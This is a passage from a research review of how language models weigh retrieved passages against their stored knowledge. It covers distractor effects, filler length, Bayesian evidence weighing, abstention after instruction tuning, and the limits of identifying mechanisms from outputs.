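The attention measure mostly tracks rival codes. In prompts without one, where losses were small, it explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the low share of attention may accompany the loss without causing it. All of these results come from small models on one artificial task. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival code, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of merely similar statements in a long prompt.

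#### Why masking is a poor test of length

Liu applied the masking method to the same retrieval task. At 32,000 tokens, masking the filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. If length caused the loss, visible filler should have lowered accuracy at least as much, because it adds the same distance and can also take attention. Liu attributes the loss to the long gap that masking leaves in the positions, with nothing to attend to in between, which never occurs in training. A model's loss with masked filler is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary text of that length would affect it. The effect also varies in size, and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

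The original finding on MMLU did hold up when Liu repeated it. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. A further comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B used 4,096 tokens of each kind of filler:

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace did by far the most harm, so it isn't a neutral filler either, at least for this model at this length. The neutral text lowered the score by only 1.6 points, but Liu did not test it on MMLU at greater lengths. Du and colleagues used essays as visible, ordinary filler, and 30,000 tokens of them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 24.2 points. Liu's result for simple retrieval therefore does not show that length does little harm when a model has to reason or recall facts. The content of the essays may have contributed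 to the drop, and a test with equally long neutral text would help to settle this.

#### Real passages

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, tested a setting closer to ordinary retrieval. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with one passage containing the answer and many that did not, then varied the share of hard distractors. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a search program had ranked as relevant to the question, excluding any found to contain the answer. The other distractors were random passages or repeated filler sentences.

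The first 10% of hard distractors did much of the damage. On one question set, they caused 58% of the total loss in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with the 10% that a steady decline would give. The softmax formula explains this shape. If a and b are the combined weights that a prompt full of easy or hard distractors would have relative to the answer passage, and p is the hard share, the passage keeps about this much attention:

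a*(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb)

The instructions and the question also add a constant to the denominator. When b is much larger than a, even a small p makes the denominator large, and each additional hard distractor then changes the share less than the one before. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) also found that competing passages did harm when length stayed nearly fixed.

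Gao and colleagues differ from Liu in reporting that filtering helps mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing hard distractors helps substantially only when almost none remain. But in the formula, both a and b grow with the amount of distracting text. Shortening a prompt while keeping the same share of hard distractors also removes some of them, so a benefit from shortening does not necessarily mean that neutral length was harmful.

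### Losing the prior answer

To test whether context length suppresses a prior answer, an experimenter has to add filler to a question that the model answers from its weights. One of the studies below adds only meaningless text to the prompt, and the others add filler to a passage that contains a different answer.

#### Meaningless text

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of words made from random letters in front of benchmark questions. They tested eight models with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. The four question sets covered exam subjects, graduate-level science, very hard expert questions and short factual questions. The last set, SimpleQA Verified, measures loss of the prior answer most directly, because a model can answer its questions only from its weights.

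Average accuracy mostly stayed about the same. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any question set, and GPT-5.4's by no more than 2.1. The filler made some questions harder for a model and others easier, but these effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

Random variation in a model's output can look like such changes. The researchers collected 20 answers to each question without filler and 20 with it, two for each of ten filler texts. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even when the prompt is identical. Choosing the questions with the largest drops makes this problem worse, because it favours questions where chance contributed to the drop.

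Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by drawing both sets at random from the answers given without filler text. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average apparent change from the observed change. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the worst-affected tenth of questions appeared to lose 36.8 points. Subtracting the noise floor of 10.6 left 26.2. As a check, they used half of the answers to choose the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the drop, which was 29.0 points.

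The table gives the results for SimpleQA. The last two columns are corrected for the noise floor, and all changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without filler (%) | Average change | Average size of change per question | Drop in the worst tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.4 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
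| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.5 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.7 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.1 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.5 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

Meaningless text can therefore suppress particular prior answers, severely in some models. On average, though, it suppresses far fewer answers than irrelevant passages did in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, where GPT-4o abstained about half the time. A retrieved passage is usually much shorter than 10,000 tokens, so length is unlikely to explain losses that large.

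The pattern of changes also fits poorly with the idea that filler gradually weakens recall. If it did, accuracy on the same questions should fall further as the filler grew. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some answers on MMLU-Pro, but the changes caused by 10 tokens hardly correlated with those caused by 10,000 in GPT-5.4 (0.08) and correlated only weakly in GPT-5.5 (0.24). Sampling noise lowers such correlations, but probably not by enough to explain values this low.

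A flatter distribution could alone produce changes in both directions, because it would make likely correct answers less likely and unlikely ones more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about a question weakly predicted the size of the change (correlation 0.21) but not its direction. This doesn't test for flattening, because their measure of uncertainty is the same for questions answered correctly 20% and 80% of the time. Contextual entrainment is a less likely cause, because the invented words had almost nothing in common with the questions or answers.

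Which questions changed also depended on the model. On SimpleQA, the average correlation between models was 0.00, so an experimenter can't use one model to predict which questions will be fragile for another. More computation at answer time helped somewhat. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, the drop in its worst tenth of SimpleQA questions shrank from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

#### Filler around a conflicting passage

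Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested the direction of the effect that dilution predicts. They kept questions for which a model gave one consistent answer closed-book, then supplied a passage with a different answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave their prior answers more often as the prompt grew. The filler therefore weakened the passage's influence on the answer instead of suppressing the prior.

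The conflict in this test was mild, because the passages often described someone else with the same name. For example, one model's prior was that Wang Nan was a table tennis player, and the passage was about a speed skater called Wang Nan. The results also include only answers that match one of the two sources, so they would not show a rise in abstentions or other errors.

Fu and colleagues then changed the position encoding using STRING (An et al., 2024), which replaces long distances between tokens with shorter ones that were common in training. This helped the models use relevant passages, but it also made them give fewer correct prior answers when the text was irrelevant or unhelpful. With the ordinary encoding, the models increasingly ignored irrelevant text as it grew longer and answered from their weights, whereas with STRING they more often took a wrong answer from it. STRING doesn't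 remove any tokens, so the number of tokens alone cannot explain how the models behaved with the ordinary encoding. Distance must matter too, and it can preserve a prior answer by making the passage harder to use.

*Memory vs. Context?* reports a less consistent pattern across 31 open models. Each prompt stated a false capital for a country, continued with 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells, and then asked for the capital. The researchers measured how often each model preferred the false capital to the real one.

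In Pythia-2.8B, the filler raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%. The share also rose in several other models, including Qwen3-1.7B (by 18.2 points) and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ministral 3 (by 22.8). But in many newer models the filler lowered the share of context answers, and the models gave the prior answer more often. The share fell by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral 3.

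Dilution or distance could explain the falls if either weakens the false statement more than the question. Plain dilution does not explain the rise in Pythia, because it gives no reason for the false statement to gain so much. Position also plays a part. Moving the false statement from before the filler to after it, next to the question, cut Pythia-2.8B's context answers from 92.5% to 40.7% at the same length. If models simply copied the most recent statement, we would expect the opposite.

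Filler with competing content had a more consistent effect. When the filler was true statements about other countries' capitals, nearly all the Pythia models gave fewer context answers as it got longer. With 512 tokens of this filler, Pythia-1.4B's share of context answers was 29.6% when the false statement came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle.

Small changes in wording could matter more than 128 tokens of filler. Repeating the false statement once, without any filler, raised context answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. Qwen3-14B never gave the prior answer to the standard question, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The tests used plain text without the chat format that many of the newer models expect, so filler could have a different effect in normal use. Experiments that compare prompts of different lengths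 therefore need to keep the question's wording and the passage's position fixed, because a change in either could be mistaken for an effect of length.

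## Weighing evidence, learned deference and abstention

Neither copying nor diluted attention explains why a model answers "unknown" to a question it can answer closed-book. Two other explanations concern how the model has learned to use a passage. It may weigh the passage as evidence about the answer, or training may have taught it to answer only from supplied text and to decline when the text lacks the answer.

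### The passage as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that a rational reader should hold after seeing new evidence. For a question q, a passage c, a prior answer a and a context answer b, it is a sum in log-odds:

ln[p(a | c, q) / p(b | c, q)] = ln[p(a | q) / p(b | q)] + ln[p(c | a, q) / p(c | b, q)]

The last term compares how probable the passage would be if a were true with how probable it would be if b were true. It is negative when the passage supports b, and it doesn't depend on the strength of the prior.

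Putting a number on that term requires an assumption about the source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the source's reliability r, the probability that the answer it supplies is correct. If a mistaken source is equally likely to supply any of the wrong answers, then with n candidates the shift towards the supplied answer is:

ln[r / (1 − r)] + ln(n − 1)

Suppose a model considers ten musicians for the question about the burning guitar, with a prior of 0.90 for Hendrix and 0.03 for Townshend. A passage from a source that is right 80% of the time credits Townshend. The shift is ln(4) + ln(9) = 3.58 in Townshend's favour:

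- prior log-odds of Hendrix against Townshend: ln(0.90 / 0.03) = 3.40
- shift from the passage: −3.58
- log-odds with the passage: −0.18

The odds have shifted from 30 to 1 in favour of Hendrix to 6 to 5 in favour of Townshend. If the source were right only half the time, Hendrix would still lead by 10 to 3. If the 80% source had instead named a musician with a prior of 0.001, Hendrix would lead by 25 to 1. A model that weighs evidence this way should therefore follow a passage less often when its prior answer is strong, when the context answer is implausible, or when the source is unreliable.

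A model could also use the passage without following Bayes' rule exactly. *Evidence Integration* splits the change in each candidate's log-probability into a multiple of its log prior and an amount added only for the supplied answer. Under Bayes' rule with evenly spread errors, the multiple is zero. A multiple of −0.5 would halve every gap between the prior log-probabilities, and −1 would erase the prior.

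### Prior confidence and implausible answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested two of these predictions on six models of the time. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage by set amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with slight, significant or comical variants. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

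The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer when the model's closed-book answer was right and the passage was wrong.

| Model | Correct prior answer | False context answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 |

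When only the passage was right, the same models gave its answer 79% to 90% of the time. They adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the original. In the three models with available token probabilities, adoption also fell as the probability of the closed-book answer rose. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.10 to −0.45, so a 10-point rise in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 points in adoption.

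Both trends match the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but the slopes are a weak test of the rule. If all the wrong candidates have equal priors, the context answer overtakes the prior answer exactly when r exceeds the prior answer's probability. Adoption should then drop in a single step, and a gentle slope would come from mixing passages that vary in apparent reliability. Wu and colleagues did not measure r, so almost any downward slope could fit the rule.

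Their attempt to improve the models' answers is more informative. For each question, they took the average token probability of the closed-book answer and of the answer given with the passage, ranked each against the same kind of answer to other questions, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. If GPT-4o had already weighed its own confidence correctly, such a simple rule should have helped little. However, the test contained far more false passages than ordinary retrieval would return, so a model that treats passages as usually accurate would do badly on it even if it weighed evidence sensibly.

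Newer models fit the account less well, since most of those in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* followed a lone false sentence however well known its subject was. A Bayesian reader that gave its own answer a probability of 0.99, and considered the alternatives equally likely, would switch only if it considered the unsourced sentence more than 99% reliable. These models followed the text at rates close to 100%, which can hide a difference in log-odds, so the result doesn't prove that they ignored their priors. It does show that if they weighed their priors against the text, they heavily favoured the text until the instructions changed.

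### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

Du and colleagues average their persuasion score over many contexts to get a susceptibility score for each question:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Here ψ is the persuasion score and p(c) is the probability of each context. If the prior p(a | q) equals the average of the answer distributions over these contexts, χ is the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces the answer's entropy on average. A prior measured closed-book need not equal this average, so χ may not exactly equal the mutual information in practice.

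Du and colleagues calculated both scores for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 kinds of question, each with 50 real and 50 invented subjects and 600 short contexts. Contexts that mentioned the subject were significantly more persuasive than others for 95% to 100% of the open questions, depending on the model. Adding "definitely" to a statement made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. Du and colleagues suggest that the word may make the token "Yes" more likely. If the models were treating "definitely" as a sign of reliability, as a Bayesian reader might, it should have helped with both kinds of question.

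In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real subjects than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 open questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). This supports the idea that context changes an answer less when the model's prior is stronger, but familiarity explains only a small part of the variation.

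*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du et al., 2025) introduces a targeted persuasion score, which measures how much closer the context brings the distribution to a chosen target. The ordinary persuasion score does not measure this direction. In its basic form, with one target answer, the targeted score equals the change in that answer's probability. In the earlier table of invented probabilities for the guitar question, with Townshend as the target, it would be +0.65 when probability moved to Townshend and −0.02 when it moved to abstention. The ordinary score did not distinguish these cases. Other forms of the targeted score give partial credit to similar answers, such as four stars when the target is five.

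### Do models take the source into account?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one attribute of an invented entity, such as a person or place. They then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. All the models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and all 13 preferred newspapers and social media accounts with larger audiences to those with smaller ones.

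These results show that models can adjust for apparent reliability, as the account requires. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. Repetition alone adds no evidence, so under Bayes' rule the answer should not change. The test also used invented facts to exclude prior knowledge, so it shows how models choose between two passages. They might give less weight to the source when a passage contradicts something they know.

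More general tests of belief updating give mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' updates with those implied by Bayes' theorem and found a higher correlation in larger and more capable models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they update in context. Both findings can be true because correlation ignores scale. A model that always updated twice as much as it should would still have a perfect correlation. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior gave a probability of 0.51 after reading experimental evidence, whereas formally combining the prior and the evidence gave 0.74. The paper suggests instruction tuning as a likely cause but did not test this.

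Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, removed the uncertainty about the prior by training small transformers from scratch on 9 million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. In 5% of games the lock has changed and only another tool works. In the rest, the key still fails 20% of the time by chance. Each failure therefore adds ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.61 to the log-odds that the lock has changed, which raises the probability from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The models gave the other tool a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

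Reinforcement learning that rewarded winning then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. The better choice is to try the key again after one failure and switch after two, so the models had become more decisive but less calibrated. A transformer can therefore learn to weigh evidence almost perfectly when its training data demonstrate it, and later training can replace that habit with behaviour that earns reward. The evidence here was the outcome of an action, which may be easier to learn from than the reliability of a retrieved passage.

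### Why irrelevant text is hard to explain as evidence

A random note about Warren Beatty's first film is equally likely to turn up whether Hendrix or Townshend burned the guitar. The log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then ln(1) = 0, so the prior should not change. Du and colleagues' finding that irrelevant contexts are less persuasive is consistent with this, but the frequent abstentions in other experiments are not.

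One could reply that abstention is a decision, not a belief. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. Answering then has a positive expected score if the model's confidence p is greater than k / (1 + k). A model that is 90% sure should therefore abstain only if k is greater than 9. Such a penalty might be reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but not for a quiz question that the same model readily answered closed-book under the same scoring.

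The passage would also have to change how answers are scored. If training had penalised every answer that the passage did not support, even a correct one, abstaining would be the best choice however high a probability the model assigned to its own answer. The passage would then indicate what kind of task the model faces, and the explanation would no longer depend on how strongly the passage supports any answer.

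### Learned deference and abstention

Yeh and Li provide the clearest evidence for such a learned response because they compared base models with instruction-tuned versions. They sampled 200 questions from each of four question sets and added one passage at a time. A second model graded the answers, and a manual check of 50 grades found one disagreement.

The table shows the results in percent for Gemma3-27B on the questions it knew from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

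| Version | Passage | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Base | Distracting | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

With a random passage, the base model was right 89.4% of the time and the tuned model 1.7%. On the other three question sets, the base model scored 66% to 72% and the tuned model 0.2% to 2.2%. The pattern was less uniform for Llama 4, where tuning lowered the score with random passages from 91.0% to 38.7% on TriviaQA and from 74.0% to 0.4% on PopQA. Qwen3-Next-80B, which has no public base version, scored 33.9% on TriviaQA after tuning.

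The tuned Gemma also abstained on 98.1% of the TriviaQA questions that it could not answer closed-book, almost the same rate as for those it could. Its abstentions therefore depended on the text and hardly at all on its stored knowledge. Llama's depended partly on its stored knowledge, since it abstained on 58.8% of the questions it could answer closed-book and 79.2% of the others.

Adding a relevant passage to three random ones brought the tuned Gemma's score on known questions back to 87.7%. Irrelevant text did little harm as long as the answer was in the prompt, which suggests that the answer's absence triggered the abstentions. The model could have copied the answer from the relevant passage, so this recovery doesn't show that it recalled anything.

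#### Did the prompt ask for abstention?

The paper's appendix includes the prompts for grading answers and classifying passages, but not the instruction given with the questions. If that instruction told the models to use only the passage, the tuned models may have obeyed it better than the base models did. The result would then show a learned ability to follow instructions rather than a habit of abstaining whenever a passage lacks the answer.

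Such a habit probably exists to some degree. GPT-4o often abstained in the tests by Cheng and colleagues even though the instruction let it use its own knowledge, but the "unknown" option may have encouraged this. As evidence against it, results in the task-framing test of *Three Regimes* changed sharply when the instruction changed. A full test would give base and tuned models the same irrelevant passages under both permissive and strict instructions.

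Another, smaller weakness of the comparison is that Yeh and Li list one set of known questions per model, rather than separate sets for its base and tuned versions. Some of the base model's errors may therefore be on questions it could not answer even without a passage. That would make the base model look more easily distracted than it is, so this bias cannot explain why the tuned version did so much worse.

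#### What changes inside the model

Yeh and Li also examined the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. In the tuned models, a random passage moved these activations far from their closed-book values, and the models abstained more often when the shift was larger. The base models' activations shifted little. A large change at the final layer is expected because that layer directly determines the answer, so the intermediate layers are more informative about how the abstention develops. In Llama 4, random passages became distinguishable from relevant and distracting ones by layer 23, while relevant and distracting passages remained mixed until about layer 35.

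The tuned model thus detects a gross mismatch well before it produces an answer. This is consistent with a learned rule for off-topic text, but it doesn't show whether the model stops recalling the fact or recalls it and then abstains.

#### Training on examples with supplied text

Comparing base and tuned models cannot identify which part of the tuning caused the change. Experiments that vary the training examples come closer to identifying it. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that models tuned on examples with supplied text relied more on such text and less on their weights. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters with different amounts of context. More context in training improved accuracy when the test prompt contained supporting text, but generally reduced it when the text was missing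 or contradicted the correct answer. Both studies support learned deference, though neither establishes that training on such examples caused Gemma's abstentions.

### Tuning can also strengthen the prior

Instruction tuning does not always make models defer to text. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked three older models during tuning and tested them with passages that contradicted what they had already learned. Reliance on the passages first rose and then fell. During Llama2-7B's tuning on the TULU instruction set, the share of answers that followed passages about fictional world events rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. Scores on standard tests improved throughout.

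The explanation is that the training data contains two kinds of example. Some can be answered only from the supplied text, such as a question about which instrument an unknown person called Emmy played. Others come with text that repeats what the model already knows, such as a passage about Einstein playing the violin. Early in training, the model makes large errors on the first kind, and correcting them teaches it to use the text. Once those errors shrink, the remaining gains come from the second kind, where recalling the fact also works, so training shifts the model back towards relying on facts stored in its weights.

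Goyal and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the text, and reliance on the passage then barely fell. When they instead removed examples about countries and capitals, reliance still fell in a test on capitals, so the model was not just memorising the tested facts. Reliance also fell when they kept only examples that came with text. They also proved that reliance would rise and then fall in a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. In Llama, average attention to the passage rose and fell in the same way, though they do not claim that attention caused the change in answers.

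In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that tuning can weaken a model's use of supplied text. In the paper's 2024 version, they report that few examples in three common tuning sets depend on such text, which could teach a model to give it less weight.

Later work shows that the wording of the passage matters. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and tuned versions of three small models. They stated the same false claim either in one bare sentence or in a coherent passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each version gave the false answer, in percent.

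| Model | Bare sentence, base | Bare sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, base | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning made these models much more resistant to a falsehood stated in a bare sentence but hardly protected them from one presented in a longer, coherent passage. This looks like weighing of evidence, since the passage gives more apparent support. But the passage also repeats the false answer, which could strengthen copying. After a bare sentence, the tuned models more often gave neither the false answer nor their prior one, so part of their resistance was not a return to the prior.

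The results of Goyal and colleagues are compatible with those of Yeh and Li, because a model can learn both to prefer its own answer when a passage contradicts that answer and to abstain when a passage is off-topic. But "instruction tuning" is too broad a cause, since its effect depends on the examples and the stage of training. *Memory vs. Context?* also found mixed effects of post-training.

### Policies and the components behind them

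Evidence weighing and learned deference both describe a policy, a rule for how the model's answer depends on the question, passage and instruction. Copying and weaker recall describe components that could carry out such a rule. A policy explanation and a component explanation can therefore both be true of the same answer.

In the worked case, the passage shifted the log-odds by 3.58 towards Townshend. An attention head could produce that shift by copying "Townshend" and adding 3.58 to its logit. If the head added less for an unreliable source, the model would be weighing evidence by means of copying. A model that abstains on off-topic text might do so through later layers that raise the logit of "unknown" above that of a fully recalled "Hendrix". Alternatively, an early mismatch signal might stop attention heads from carrying "Hendrix" to the final position.

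Pandere and colleagues found that the attention heads that mattered most for choosing between prior and context answers were largely the same before and after tuning, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the five strongest context heads lowered the base models' rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points. Tuning had changed the models' policy mostly by adjusting how strongly existing heads acted, without building a new mechanism.

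The two levels still constrain each other. A random passage did little harm to the base version of Gemma3-27B on quiz questions. If adding text to a transformer unavoidably caused dilution or weaker recall, the passage should have harmed the base version too, because it has the same architecture as the tuned one. Whatever components produce the tuned version's abstentions, training must have changed how they respond to that passage.

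## Why different mechanisms can produce the same answers

Data identify a mechanism when, together with stated assumptions, they rule out every other candidate. They can't identify which of two mechanisms is at work if the two are observationally equivalent, meaning they give identical outputs on every prompt tested. Equivalence depends on what the researcher records and which prompts they try. For example, two mechanisms may always give the same top answer but assign different probabilities to the others, or they may agree on one set of prompts but disagree on a larger one.

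*SIFT* (2026), a study of how to verify a model's written reasoning, gives a theorem that if two mechanisms respond identically to every intervention available to a detector, neither a larger detector nor more observations from the same interventions can separate them. Asking 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of the prior shift, but it does not rule out any explanation that predicts that shift.

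### An example with three cities

Suppose a model has to name the capital of France, and only three answers are possible: Paris, London and a third city. Their closed-book logits are 4, 0 and 1. A passage then states that the capital is London. Consider three accounts of what the passage does:

- Account A: copying adds 6 to London's logit.
- Account B: weaker recall takes 3 from Paris's logit, and copying adds 3 to London's.
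- Account C: the passage takes 3 from Paris's logit and 3 from the third city's, and copying adds 3 to London's.

| Case | Logits (Paris, London, third city) | Probability of Paris | Probability of London | Probability of the third city | Log-odds, Paris against London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 4, 0, 1 | 0.936 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 4 |
| Account A | 4, 6, 1 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 | −2 |
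| Account B | 1, 3, 1 | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | −2 |
| Account C | 1, 3, −2 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 | −2 |

The log-odds of Paris against London fall by 6 in every account. This change equals the change in Paris's logit minus the change in London's, so many other pairs of changes would produce it too. If the passage lowered Paris's logit by 6 and left the others unchanged, the logits would be −2 for Paris, 0 for London and 1 for the third city. The log-odds of Paris against London would still be −2, but the model's most likely answer would be the third city, with a probability of 0.71.

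A researcher who records only the top answer sees "London" under A, B and C. In 100 sampled answers, the third city should appear about once or not at all under A and about 11 times under B. If the provider reports probabilities, the researcher can tell A from B in a single run by checking the third city's probability.

Even then, a probability of 0.107 for the third city is a sign of weaker recall only if the passage left that city's logit unchanged. If the passage instead left Paris's logit unchanged, added 6 to London's and added 3 to the third city's, perhaps because it mentioned both London and the third city, the logits would be 4, 6 and 4. These are B's logits with 3 added to each, so the probabilities would be exactly the same as B's.

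No output can separate A from C, because C is A with 3 taken from every logit. Adding any constant k to all the logits leaves the softmax unchanged:

exp(z_i + k) / Σ_j exp(z_j + k) = exp(k) · exp(z_i) / (exp(k) · Σ_j exp(z_j)) = p(i)

A and C can describe different events inside the model, even though their final logits differ only by a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the answer. Suppose that the same attention heads supply London's gain in both accounts, and that someone switches those heads off while the passage stays in the prompt. Under A, the logits return to 4, 0 and 1, and Paris has a probability of 0.94. Under C, they become 1, 0 and −2, and Paris has a probability of only 0.71. The accounts therefore make different predictions, but testing them requires mechanistic access.

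The probabilities of K answers determine K − 1 differences between their logits. Each logit is a sum of contributions, which in Llama-3.1-8B come from more than a thousand components. With three cities, we therefore know two differences but not the over 3,000 contributions that produce them. Recording a fourth city adds one more difference and over a thousand unknowns. This is why Farahani and colleagues had to measure the contributions to the correct and the wrong answer inside the model.

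### Mimicry in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, because they also had to infer internal processes from responses. They disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question. A theory about the form of a representation predicts no behaviour until it also specifies the processes that use the representation, and a change in those processes can offset a change in the representation.

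Anderson's proof divides a theory into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and D turns the result into a response. Let f translate each representation in the first theory into a different one in the second, and let some computation reverse f. The second theory can then mimic the first with these processes:

E* = f ∘ E

T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹

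D* = D ∘ f⁻¹

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f before it, so D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus.

Anderson illustrated this with a task in which people see a tilted letter and judge whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. In a propositional theory, the mind holds a description of the letter's lines and angles and changes the letter's orientation value slightly at each step. The two theories predict the same judgements, and also the same response times if corresponding steps take equally long.

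Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies he listed included the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish alternative models and the assumption that an invertible function links their states. The theorem shows only that a theorist who can choose the processes freely can always build a model that mimics another. Two theories with fixed processes can still make different predictions. Anderson accepted that data can refute a particular combination of representation and process, and with it every equivalent combination. He also thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one kind of code or several, but he expected researchers to need decisive physiological data to learn what the codes are like.

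Explanations of prior suppression are similarly flexible. If copying gives the passage's answer a fixed boost, that can explain why the passage overrides well-known facts less often than obscure ones. Weaker recall can explain the same pattern if the passage disturbs weakly stored facts more than strongly stored ones. Both accounts fit because neither specifies in advance how large its effect should be or what the effect depends on.

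#### Serial and parallel search

A second dispute in psychology shows that better experiments can sometimes overcome mimicry. When people check whether an item is on a list they have memorised, their response time rises in nearly a straight line with the length of the list. In 1966 Saul Sternberg interpreted this as serial search, in which the mind checks one item at a time, and many psychologists came to treat a straight line as proof of it.

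Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explained why both serial and parallel searches can produce search times that rise in a straight line with the number of items. Suppose that checking one item takes 40 milliseconds at full capacity. A serial search through four items takes 160 milliseconds. A parallel search that divides the same capacity equally among the four checks each at a quarter of the speed, so it also takes 160 milliseconds. The straight line shows that capacity is limited, but not whether the search is serial or parallel.

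Other designs can separate large classes of serial and parallel models. In one, every item on display is a target and people may respond as soon as they find one. Serial search then takes the same average time for any number of items, because the first item checked is always a target. Under most parallel models, responses get faster as the number of targets grows, because people can respond as soon as any one item has been identified. Results from this design have mostly favoured parallel search. Townsend stresses that each method has its own assumptions and recommends using more than one.

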